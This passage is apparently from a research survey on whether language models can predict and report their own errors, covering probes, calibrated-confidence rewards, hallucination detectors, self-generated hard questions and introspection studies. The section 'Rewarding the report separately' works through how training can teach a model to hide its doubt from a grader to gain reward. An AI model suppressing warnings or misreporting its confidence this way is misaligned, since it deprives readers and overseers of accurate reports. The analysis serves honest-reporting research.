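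P(IK) also responded to information in the prompt, although the head had been trained on questions alone. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question. Hints for maths problems also raised P(IK), and longer hints raised it more. Misleading hints raised it too, but by less than good ones.

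A correct P(IK) doesn't always measure knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the counterexample of asking a model to name a composite number between 1 and 100. About 75% of those numbers are composite, so a model that picks at random will succeed about that often even if it can't tell a composite number from a prime.

Later researchers have mostly used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal features (its hidden state) without changing the model. The obvious control is a classifier that reads only the question, and *HARISSA* (2026), a paper on running small language models on local devices, includes one. The table gives AUROC for predicting whether the model's answer will be right.

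| Questions | Text of the question only | Probe before the answer | Probe after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam (MedQA) | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Mixed reasoning (BBH) | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

The probe's predictions were better than those made from the text alone on both sets, but much of what it could predict about the reasoning tasks could also be predicted from the question. The largest gain came from waiting until the model had written its answer, which doesn't help a system that has to decide beforehand whether to pass a question to a larger model.

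Pre-answer probes showed even less advantage over baselines in other recent papers. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), using the hidden state to predict correctness raised accuracy by 2.4 percentage points over the best baseline built from the prompt, but lowered it by 2.5 points on questions about obscure subjects. Both differences are within the noise. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) tested models that write conclusions from a set of premises. A baseline with four features, including the number of premises and the prompt's length, beat every pre-answer probe under transfer.

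That paper also found that careless labeling can create a misleading signal. A program that counted a conclusion as correct if it contained the right keywords passed 15.7% of conclusions, while two stronger language models, judging strictly, passed only 5.5%. Keyword matching depends partly on an answer's length and format, so a probe could predict the label from those without any information about whether the reasoning was sound.

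Once a model has started to reason, a report from a probe may describe how that attempt is going, as well as how hard the question is. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a probe to read the hidden state 48 tokens into the reasoning. Among 412 attempts that had not yet stated an answer, 45 of which later went wrong, the probe predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.758. Across different questions, features of the question did about as well. But the probe still had some predictive signal between two attempts at the same question, which a baseline that reads only the question can't distinguish.

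Asking a question also changes the hidden state. In *What Am I Missing?* (2026), a student model solving maths problems can ask a teacher model questions. A probe that read the student's hidden states from both before and after it wrote a question predicted the student's final success better than a probe that read only one of them, even though the teacher had not yet replied. This is some of the most direct support for the idea that a question carries information about the asker. However, a trained probe extracted this information from the hidden states, and an observer who reads only the question may not be able to.

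### A confidence that earns a reward

Developers often train language models to reason by giving one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. An answer of "I don't know" then earns the same as a mistake, so guessing always pays. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q after its answer and added a proper score to the reward. Let z be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

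R = z − (q − z)²

At q = 1, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1. At q = 0.5, they earn 0.75 and −0.25. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

For any answer, the model earns the most reward by stating a confidence q equal to p, the probability that the answer is right. The reward is then p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right, so in principle the model loses no accuracy by stating its true confidence.

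Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the squared score alone, an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right would earn −0.24 on average, while an absurd answer given with a confidence of 0 would earn 0, which is the maximum. The point for correctness raises the honest answer to 0.36 and leaves the absurd one at 0. A logarithmic score is also proper, but its penalty has no limit, so the absurd answer can again earn more than the honest one. If the honest answer has probability p of being right, its expected reward would be p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is negative whenever p is below about 0.65.

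Because the expected reward is p², the new reward encourages less improvement than the ordinary reward on questions the model nearly always fails. Damani and colleagues don't discuss this side effect. Raising the chance of success from 0 to 10% adds only 0.01 to the expected reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. Under the ordinary reward, both would add 0.10.

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, but for two-thirds of the questions, Damani and colleagues had removed one or both of the paragraphs with the needed facts. Calibration error is calculated by sorting answers into bins by stated confidence, then averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins.

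| Report | Accuracy | Calibration error | Squared score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, before this training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Stated confidence, rewarded for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Word probabilities from that model | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Separate classifier for that model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| Stated confidence, combined reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 |

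On HotpotQA, the combined reward lowered accuracy by 0.9 points compared with the ordinary reward. On six other datasets, it raised average accuracy by 2.3 points, to 56.2%. Calibration improved far more, with the error falling from 0.37 to 0.03 on HotpotQA and from 0.46 to 0.21 on the other datasets.

The model with the ordinary reward evidently gave a confidence near 100% every time. It got 37% of the questions wrong, and a constant confidence of 100% would produce exactly its calibration error, squared score and AUROC. That makes it a weak baseline. A model that was right 62.1% of the time and always gave 62.1% as its confidence would have no calibration error and a squared score of 0.235. The trained report scored 0.21, so most of the improvement came from lowering confidence overall, and only a small part from telling hard questions from easy ones.

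The word probabilities had the best AUROC on HotpotQA, just as class probability often did in the image benchmarks. Their score comes from a slightly different set of answers, so a gap of 0.03 may mean little. On the six other datasets their AUROC fell to 0.60, while that of the trained confidence stayed at 0.68. The trained confidence therefore seems to be the better choice for unfamiliar questions.

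Damani and colleagues also prompted the model trained with the ordinary reward to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence. Its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the combined reward had an error of 0.09 without such an analysis, so changing the reward reduced the error much more than adding the instruction did.

In a similar experiment with maths problems, the combined reward reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 and left accuracy almost unchanged (72.7%, compared with 72.9% for the ordinary reward). Showing the model 500 worked examples of uncertainty analysis beforehand reduced the error further, to 0.08, but also lowered the model's accuracy on unrelated tasks from 50.9% to 43.8%.

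Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the reward does not distinguish ambiguity in the input from weakness in the model. Low confidence on a HotpotQA question could mean that the model read the paragraphs badly, or that the paragraph it needed was missing.

Later work builds on this reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) also subtracts a squared score from the point for correctness, and it uses the confidence that the model states during its reasoning as well as after the answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) aims to express confidence in ordinary language. In one of its procedures, a model receives sentences from an answer, tagged with confidence levels, and a list of phrases suited to each level. It is asked to turn them into natural text that conveys the same confidence. The resulting text expresses confidence sentence by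 sentence instead of giving one percentage for the whole answer.

### Marks on invented names

Long answers often mix true and false statements, so a single confidence score for the whole answer may not be very useful. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations while the model is writing, in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. They chose these because each has a clear start and end in the text, whereas a claim may not be complete until the end of a sentence.

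The training signal comes from fact-checking. A language model wrote long answers to thousands of questions. A second model, Claude 4 Sonnet, then searched the web for each name, date or citation and labelled it as supported, unsupported or impossible to decide. Obeso and colleagues counted items with either of the last two labels as invented.

The simplest probe takes the hidden state h at each token and computes

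p = σ(w · h + b)

where σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The score of a whole name or date is the highest score of any token in it. Part of the probe's loss also uses this highest score, because an error often sits in one place. In "born in 2002", for example, only the last digits may be wrong, and the probe should not have to flag "born".

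A stronger version also trains a small set of extra weights inside the language model. The table compares both versions against two measures of uncertainty, using AUROC on answers by Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. To compute semantic entropy, a program groups several answers to the same question by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups.

| Answers | Word-level entropy | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | Probe with added weights |
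|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The probes' advantage was largest on long answers, probably because entropy, like Codex's low-probability highlights, also marks places where several words would do equally well. The probes learn from the fact-checking labels to ignore that ambiguity. Their flags should therefore mark mostly the model's weaknesses, since a better-trained model could have given the right name.

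The labels are imperfect. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. In texts with planted errors, the labelling procedure found 80.6% of the errors but also rejected 15.8% of the unchanged names and facts. Counting undecided cases as invented can also mislabel real but obscure people, so some flags may mark things that are hard to look up rather than invented.

Even with an AUROC of 0.90, many of the flags are false alarms, and the proportion rises as language models improve and invent fewer names. At a threshold that flags 10% of the real names, the stronger probe flags about 70% of the invented ones. If an answer contains 100 names and 20 are invented, the probe flags 14 invented names and 8 real ones, so about two flags in three are correct. If only 5 are invented, it flags 3 or 4 of them and 9 or 10 real names, so about one flag in four is correct.

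The method also misses some errors by design, such as an answer that connects two real people who never met, because neither name is invented. Obeso and colleagues recognise this limit, but found that the probes also detected wrong answers to maths problems, with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.88 on Llama-3.3-70B. The probes may therefore pick up a more general sign of error than their training labels cover.

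Adding weights inside the model can change what it writes. When training did little to preserve the model's earlier behaviour, some versions began to acknowledge uncertainty more often, although the training had rewarded only detection. Obeso and colleagues prefer to penalise the model for departing from its original word probabilities. On the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, this penalty kept the AUROC at 0.89 with almost no change in the text.

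### Declining to answer

A program can also use a flag to stop an answer. Obeso and colleagues had a program that monitored the probe's scores while Llama-3.3-70B answered short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. If any token scored above a threshold, the program halted the model and returned "I don't know".

Without the program, the model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Out of 100 questions, that is fewer than 24 right answers, more than 56 wrong ones and about 20 refusals. So the model declined only about a quarter of the questions it failed to answer correctly. Lower thresholds made the remaining answers more accurate, but Obeso and colleagues estimate that meaningfully reducing invented facts would mean losing about half of the correct answers.

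Those figures date from September 2025 and are for an open model released in December 2024, so they are weak evidence about the leading systems of 2026. How often a model declines also depends heavily on its training, as Gul and colleagues showed when they penalized searching.

More reasoning doesn't seem to solve the problem by itself. Damani and colleagues cite AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark by Kirichenko and colleagues, which found that language models often fail to decline to answer when they should, and that training them to reason often makes this worse. One would expect this when training rewards "I don't know" no more than a wrong answer.

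### Questions that a model is likely to fail

Besides flagging questions that people ask it, a model could write new questions to look for cases that are difficult for it. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) used this method, called Self-Challenge, in *See What LLMs Cannot Answer* to describe GPT-4's weaknesses in a form people can read.

Chen and colleagues began with 189 questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly. They gave GPT-4 the questions, its answers and the correct answers, and it summarised its failures as 14 patterns. It then wrote new questions for each pattern. People checked which ones it got wrong, and GPT-4 used their comments to make the pattern more precise. After two rounds, the researchers kept eight patterns. One is that GPT-4 struggles with sentences that have several clauses, and its description includes instructions for writing such sentences. No training takes place, and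 the score is the share of new questions that the model gets wrong.

GPT-4 used the eight patterns to write questions about 30 new topics. Chen and colleagues removed questions that were open-ended or didn't follow their pattern, leaving 1,835. GPT-4 answered 45.0% of these correctly.

| Pattern | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Manipulating text, such as letters within words | 9.2% |
| Complex counting or identification | 22.4% |
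| Ambiguous times and confusion between events | 38.3% |
| Recursive and unusual patterns | 41.7% |
| Sentences with many clauses | 57.4% |
| Bias towards well-known information | 65.6% |
| Questions about things that may not exist | 67.6% |
| Complex logic and paradoxes | 68.1% |

The first two patterns are useful reports of weakness. A person can count the letters in a word, so the difficulty comes from the model. Chen and colleagues attribute it to the model processing text in chunks, called tokens, rather than letter by letter.

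The last four are less convincing. Chen and colleagues tried to discard any pattern if GPT-4 answered more than half of its trial questions correctly, yet GPT-4 answered more than half of the final questions correctly for each of these four. The trials used only 40 questions per pattern in each round, so some patterns may have passed by chance. They also report no comparison with ordinary questions on the same topics, so it's hard to say whether a 68% success rate on logic reveals a weakness.

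More training data helped with only one pattern. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama 2 model on 500 of the questions. Its accuracy rose from 7.6% to 31.1% on questions about things that may not exist, but only from 7.4% to 10.4% overall. Five hundred examples is very few, but the result suggests that a readable description of a weakness may not be enough to repair it.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, had a model write difficult questions in order to train itself. Two copies of a language model take the roles of Challenger and Solver. The Challenger writes maths problems, and the Solver answers each one ten times. Let p̂ be the share of answers that agree with the most common one. The question's score is

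1 − 2|p̂ − 1/2|

minus a penalty if many questions in the same batch use similar wording. Reinforcement learning trains the Challenger to write questions with high scores. The Solver then trains on new questions for which between three and seven of its ten answers agreed. Nobody supplies the correct answers, so a program treats the Solver's most common answer as correct and rewards the Solver for matching it.

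After three rounds, the average maths test score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, had risen by 6.49 points. Questions from a trained Challenger helped more than questions from an untrained one. But as with the student who learned by asking about drawn scenes, a question can help the learner improve without reliably showing what it can't do.

The score measures disagreement, which can have several causes. The table shows five made-up cases before the penalty for repetition.

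| Question | The Solver's ten answers | p̂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | All right | 1.0 | 0 |
| Involves a consistent misconception | All wrong in the same way | 1.0 | 0 |
| Hard but solvable | Five right, five different errors | 0.5 | 1 |
| "Solve x² = 9", with one answer allowed | Five times 3, five times −3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Far too hard | Ten different answers | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The third and fourth questions both get the maximum score, although even a perfect solver would give varying answers to the fourth. That question has the same defect as the request to colour a grey car. The consistent misconception scores zero, even though it is the clearest weakness in the table.

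Huang and colleagues expected the filter to remove badly posed questions, because such questions often produce very little agreement. In *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), some of the same researchers found that the filter instead favored invalid questions. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, judge the validity of 200 questions sampled from each of five rounds. The valid share fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. Among the fifth-round questions that passed the filter, only 27.6% were valid, which means a valid question was roughly 40% less likely to pass than an invalid one.

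By that point, an observer who read the Solver's training questions as a list of its weaknesses would be wrong about most of them. The list would also be narrow, since three types of problem made up 59.5% of a sample from the fifth round. The repetition penalty, which compares wording, had split the most common type into 22 groups that it treated as different. The observer couldn't rely on the answers either. VentureBeat reported that the share of correct labels fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. In a similar training loop with another model, *AERO* (2026) found that only 35.1% of majority answers were correct by the fifth round.

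The invalid questions also harmed the Solver. Li and colleagues trained one copy on 1,273 questions, of which 507 were invalid, and another on the same set after GPT-5.6 Sol had repaired those 507. The copy trained on the repaired set averaged 49.9 on seven maths tests, and the other averaged 46.5. R-Zero's scores peaked in the third round, and after ten rounds the model scored 11.57 points lower than before the first round.

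Their alternative, R-Quest, first trains the Solver to answer "INVALID" when a question is badly posed, using labels from GPT-5.6 Sol. The Challenger loses points if more than half of the Solver's responses are "INVALID". Otherwise it earns the usual reward for disagreement only if the question differs in type from eight others in the batch. After ten rounds the model scored 5.75 points higher than at the start.

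R-Quest is one way to keep ambiguous questions out of a report of difficulty. If its validity check works, it rewards disagreement only on questions with a definite answer, so the disagreement points to a weakness in the Solver. It still gives no reward when the Solver repeats the same wrong answer every time, because there is no disagreement. Self-Challenge can find such errors, but only because people had already marked GPT-4's answers as wrong.

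## Whether a model knows its weak points better than an observer does

Someone who has a record of a model's marked answers, as in Self-Challenge, may not need the model's own report. If an outsider can use the questions and that record to predict the model's errors as well as the report does, the report may be accurate about which questions are hard, but it adds no information about this particular model.

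A fair test compares three forecasts of the same model's errors on the same inputs:

- the model's own report, such as a stated confidence
- a probe that reads the model's internal states
- a second model trained on the first one's record of right and wrong answers

A model has privileged access to its errors if it can predict them from internal information that an outsider can't get. In that case the report, or at least the probe, should predict the errors better than the second model does. The probe can also outperform the report if the network contains information about its errors that the report leaves out. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) describes an example in which a classifier trained on a model's internal states separated right from wrong answers with a score of 0.85, compared with 0.74 for the model's own judgement.

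An input can be hard for every model without being ambiguous. If every model fails at a sum with only one right answer, they all share a weakness. But an outside observer could have predicted the failure from other models' results, so a developer learns little when a model reports it.

### Predicting its own words

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) found evidence of privileged access by asking language models about their own hypothetical behaviour. For example, a model might be given the start of a sentence and asked for the second letter of the continuation it would write, without writing the continuation. They trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained other models on the same examples so that they had the same evidence.

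On unfamiliar sets of prompts, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so the advantage can't come from one model being better at the task. More data didn't remove the advantage either, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) cautions that inherent differences between two models could produce a gap like this without any introspection.

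Binder and colleagues suspect that the model works out its continuation internally and then extracts the letter from it. That would explain why the method failed on longer outputs. For example, when a model was asked to predict the sentiment of a film review it would write, it did no better than always guessing the most common answer.

The advantage also disappeared on a question closer to a real weakness, whether hints or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would sway the model's answer. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%.

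### Predicting its own mistakes

Simulating its own answer isn't enough for a model to predict whether that answer is right, because correctness depends on a fact about the world. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained two models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, to predict their own and each other's mistakes on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The table gives the AUROC when the predictor received only the question and when it also received the answer.

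| Whose mistakes | Predictor | Question only | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Llama | Llama | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.753 | 0.875 |

Qwen was better than Llama at finding Llama's mistakes, especially when it could read the answers. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's ability to answer more of the questions correctly, and conclude that models have little or no privileged information about whether their own answers are correct.

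The paper's argument rests partly on accuracy, which is a poor measure here. Given only the question, Llama predicted its own results with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's results with 78.2%. But Llama gets about 78.3% of the exam right, so always guessing "right" would do equally well. AUROC is more informative, and it is consistent with a small advantage for self-prediction. With only the question, self-prediction averages 0.755 across the two models and cross-prediction averages 0.743. Two pairs of smaller models in the paper have gaps of 0.009 and 0.005 in the same direction. These gaps are small and have no margins of error, so they only hint at an advantage.

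Xiao and colleagues have stronger evidence that most difficulty is shared between models. They trained one copy of a small model, Qwen3-8B, on its own record, and another on the records of eight models including itself. The second copy predicted Qwen3-8B's mistakes better (AUROC 0.867 versus 0.835), so the other models' errors evidently helped it predict its own.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Masked by Consensus* that shared difficulty can also hide private information. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's internal states or another model's states on the same question. Any two of their models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions. A probe that perfectly predicted whether the other model was right on factual questions would therefore also predict the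 first model's result about four times in five, without using the first model's states.

On the full test sets, a model's own states gave no reliable advantage. When Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, the model's own states did better on factual questions. After they added a larger model as a competitor, the three original models' own states led by 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC. There was no lead on maths.

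Choosing those questions probably exaggerates the advantage. If the other model's states contain a signal of its own success, that signal is misleading on every question in the subset. But the exaggeration can only occur if models carry such signals, so the result is still evidence that private information exists.

The contrast between facts and maths makes sense, because whether a model can name a particular film director depends on its own training, while a long calculation is hard for any model of similar ability. In line with this, the advantage on factual questions was absent in the early layers and grew in later ones, where Ashuach and colleagues think the model retrieves the fact.

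### Which kinds of task a model finds hard

A developer usually wants to know which kinds of input a model fails on, rather than its chance of error on one question. Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, tested whether 33 models that answer questions about pictures could predict this. Before a model answered any test questions, they showed it two examples of a task, such as counting objects or reading text, and asked what percentage of 100 similar questions it would get right.

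On average, 26 open models predicted an accuracy of 84% and achieved 72%. Given two kinds of task, a model's own predictions identified the harder one only 52% of the time, while the average accuracy of the other models identified it 94% of the time. GPT-6.1 Terra, a proprietary model, predicted its overall accuracy almost exactly, at 86% against an actual 87%. But it predicted its lowest accuracy for searching high-resolution pictures, which was one of its best tasks, at 94%.

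Kim and Moon estimated how well a model should do on each of 11 kinds of task from the other models' average accuracy. The difference between this estimate and the model's actual accuracy shows where it is unusually strong or weak. They adjusted the model's predictions in the same way and correlated the two sets of differences, so a model that only predicts what is hard for every model scores zero.

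The researchers also tried a signal that the model doesn't put into words. They had the model answer some questions without telling it which answers were right, then averaged the probability it gave to its own answers.

| Signal | Open models, average | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.1 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction before answering | 0.12 | −0.03 | −0.45 |
| Answer probability, five questions of each kind | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
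| Answer probability, all questions | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.49 |

With only 11 kinds of task, the correlation for a single model is noisy, and the average for the open models is more reliable. For the stated predictions, the average's 95% interval runs from −0.03 to 0.28, so these predictions may contain nothing specific to the model. For the answer probability on five questions, it runs from 0.18 to 0.34. Another model's answer probabilities on the same questions scored −0.01, so the signal doesn't come from the questions alone. When a model stated its confidence right after each answer, the score was only 0.13.

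These models carry some information about their weak points, but it appears once they start answering, and little of it reaches their reports. Kim and Moon trained three models to predict their own accuracy, but this didn't fix the problem on kinds of task left out of the training. The models learned their overall accuracy, but correctly picked which of two kinds of task they would do better on only 48% to 68% of the time.

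### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what researchers asked models to predict. A model can compute the second letter of its own reply, which an outsider can't do. But to compute whether the reply is right, it needs the right answer, which an outsider may know better.

The result also depends on which outsider the model is compared with. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) replaced a model's explanation of its answer with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations were more useful for predicting what it would do next, but the other model had seen only the question and answer. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained the outsider on the same data about the target model's behaviour that the target received, and the outsider did equally well. A model's explanation may therefore contain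 real information about the model that an outsider could also learn from a long enough record of its behaviour.

An observer sometimes needs very little information to predict a model's behavior as well as the model does. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined a test by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which a model predicts how strongly its own knowledge will compete with a false statement in the prompt. A simple classifier that received only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", matched or beat the models. For Gemma 3 27B, the classifier scored 0.57 and 0.50 on the two versions of the task, while the model scored 0.48 and 0.42.

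Models may also describe a typical AI system instead of themselves. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that a model's description of its behaviour predicted other models' behaviour nearly as well as it predicted the model's own. The paper suggests that models learned a common picture of AI assistants from text about AI assistants, and notes that nothing in models' usual training rewards them for tracking their own tendencies.

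### Planting a weakness

Comparisons between existing models leave some doubt about why a model's report is correct. A researcher could remove much of that doubt by making a model fail on a chosen kind of input, then checking whether, without further training, the model reports that kind as hard to predict. No published study seems to have done exactly this, though several come close.

After training GPT-4o to predict its own behaviour, Binder and colleagues changed that behaviour by fine-tuning the model on 1,000 replies by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This fine-tuning included no questions about the new behaviour. Where the model's replies had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. So the predictions partly followed the change, but the change was in the style and content of the replies rather than in their accuracy.

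*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* describes an experiment in which models fine-tuned to write insecure code could state "The code I write is insecure." This accurately reports a planted flaw, but the flaw applies to the models' coding in general, and anyone who had read the training examples could have said the same. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) instead tested models that were damaged without being given any examples. The researchers stored the models' internal numbers with less precision, which can make their output worse. The models didn't reliably recognise their condition, even after receiving text they had written in that state.

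Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, planted decision rules instead of errors. They fine-tuned 720 copies of a small language model to answer yes or no from ten facts, such as a car's colour and age, using a hidden rule based on one to four of those facts. Some copies also learned to explain the true rule, some to explain a false one, and some learned no explanation. An outside program then tried to predict each copy's decisions from ten examples.

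When the copies had been trained on true explanations, asking them for their reasons worked at least as well as any tool for inspecting their internal states. Copies trained without explanations mostly gave empty or invented reasons. This is the closest Pando comes to testing whether a model can explain itself without being trained to. But these copies had been trained on 100,000 bare yes-or-no decisions, which may have damaged their ability to explain anything.

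A direct test would start with two copies of a model that already reports its confidence. A researcher would train one copy to give wrong answers about a topic such as rivers and the other to give right ones, without training either copy's confidence reports. Both copies would then answer the same questions. Since the questions would be equally ambiguous for both, any difference in error rates would come from the copies' own weaknesses.

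Suppose the healthy copy gets 10% of river questions wrong and reports a 12% chance of error, while the damaged copy gets 60% wrong and reports 20%. The reported chance of error has risen by 8 points, while the true error rate has risen by 50. But if the damaged copy's reports have also risen from 12% to 18% on all other subjects, where it makes no more errors than the healthy copy, then 6 of those 8 points reflect a general loss of confidence and only 2 are specific to rivers.

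The researcher should also measure how many marked answers an outsider needs to identify the weak points as well as the model does. If 2% of questions are about rivers, someone marking randomly chosen answers has to mark about 500 to see ten about rivers. A report that singled out rivers would save most of that work. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) shows how much an outsider can find when it chooses its own inputs. The researchers planted flaws in models that predict patients' outcomes, for example by reversing the effect of age. The auditor, which could only send queries, found seven of eight such reversals in all three of its attempts. It missed the eighth, which changed the predictions least, every time.

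### Rewarding the report separately

Even if a model has private information about its errors, training may not reward it for reporting that information. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being wrong, and a grader gives a reward of 1 for each answer it accepts. If the model expresses no doubt, the grader accepts all right answers and 60% of wrong ones. If the model expresses doubt, the grader checks more carefully and accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. The expected reward is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88 without the doubt and 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 with it. Training on this reward teaches the model not to express doubt, although a reader would be better off with the warning.

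The combined reward of Damani and colleagues avoids this by rewarding accurate confidence, but it still gives the answer and the report a single score. OpenAI's December 2025 work on confessions rewards the report separately. If the grader scores the answer without reading the report, admitting doubt doesn't lower the answer's score, and the report can be graded with a proper scoring rule.

However, the report can only be as accurate as the marks the model learns from. If the grader in the example catches 40% of wrong answers, it will mark 12% of answers as wrong instead of 30%. The best report under a proper score is then 12%, because the model is rewarded for predicting the grader's marks rather than whether its answers are actually wrong. The errors the grader misses are also the ones a reader most needs to know about.

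Rewarding a network's reports separately from its answers doesn't keep the two skills separate inside the network. In *Strangers to Themselves*, researchers fine-tuned four models on records of each model's own behaviour. The models learned to predict that behaviour, but the training also changed it, so a prediction could be accurate only for an earlier version of the model. Training the report without changing the part of the network that answers, as researchers did with some loss predictors, would avoid this problem.

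### What the features leave out

Rewarding a network for accurate reports cannot make a report reveal information missing from its inputs. Suppose a network classifies photographs of mushrooms using features that record the colour of the cap but not the shape of the gills. If two mushrooms x and x′ have the same features, φ(x) = φ(x′), then any report g computed from those features gives both the same value, g(φ(x)) = g(φ(x′)).

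If 95 of 100 mushrooms with a certain set of features are edible, the network classifies all 100 as edible, and the best report it can give is a 5% chance of error for each. This report is perfectly calibrated, but the poisonous mushrooms get the same 5% as the edible ones. In a forest where half of such mushrooms are poisonous, the error rate rises to 50% while the report stays at 5%. The gills are visible in the photograph, so these errors come from a weakness in the network rather than ambiguity in the image. A separate difficulty score, computed from the photograph with its own features, might catch them, which is one argument for a score like the one that did best in Wang and Vasconcelos's test.

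Language models may likewise fail to flag false facts that they have learned firmly. Chi and colleagues, cited by Ashuach and colleagues, found that a model's internal states can look the same when it recalls a wrong fact as when it recalls a right one. If the states don't differ, a probe can't detect the error. A planted weakness should therefore come in two versions, one where the model has never learned the answers and one where it has learned the same wrong answer many times. The model's report may well include the missing knowledge but not the learned errors.

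A second model may not help either if it learned the same falsehood from similar text. It would give the same wrong answer, and its own record would show no difficulty there. To find the error, someone has to check the answer against a source that neither model learned from.
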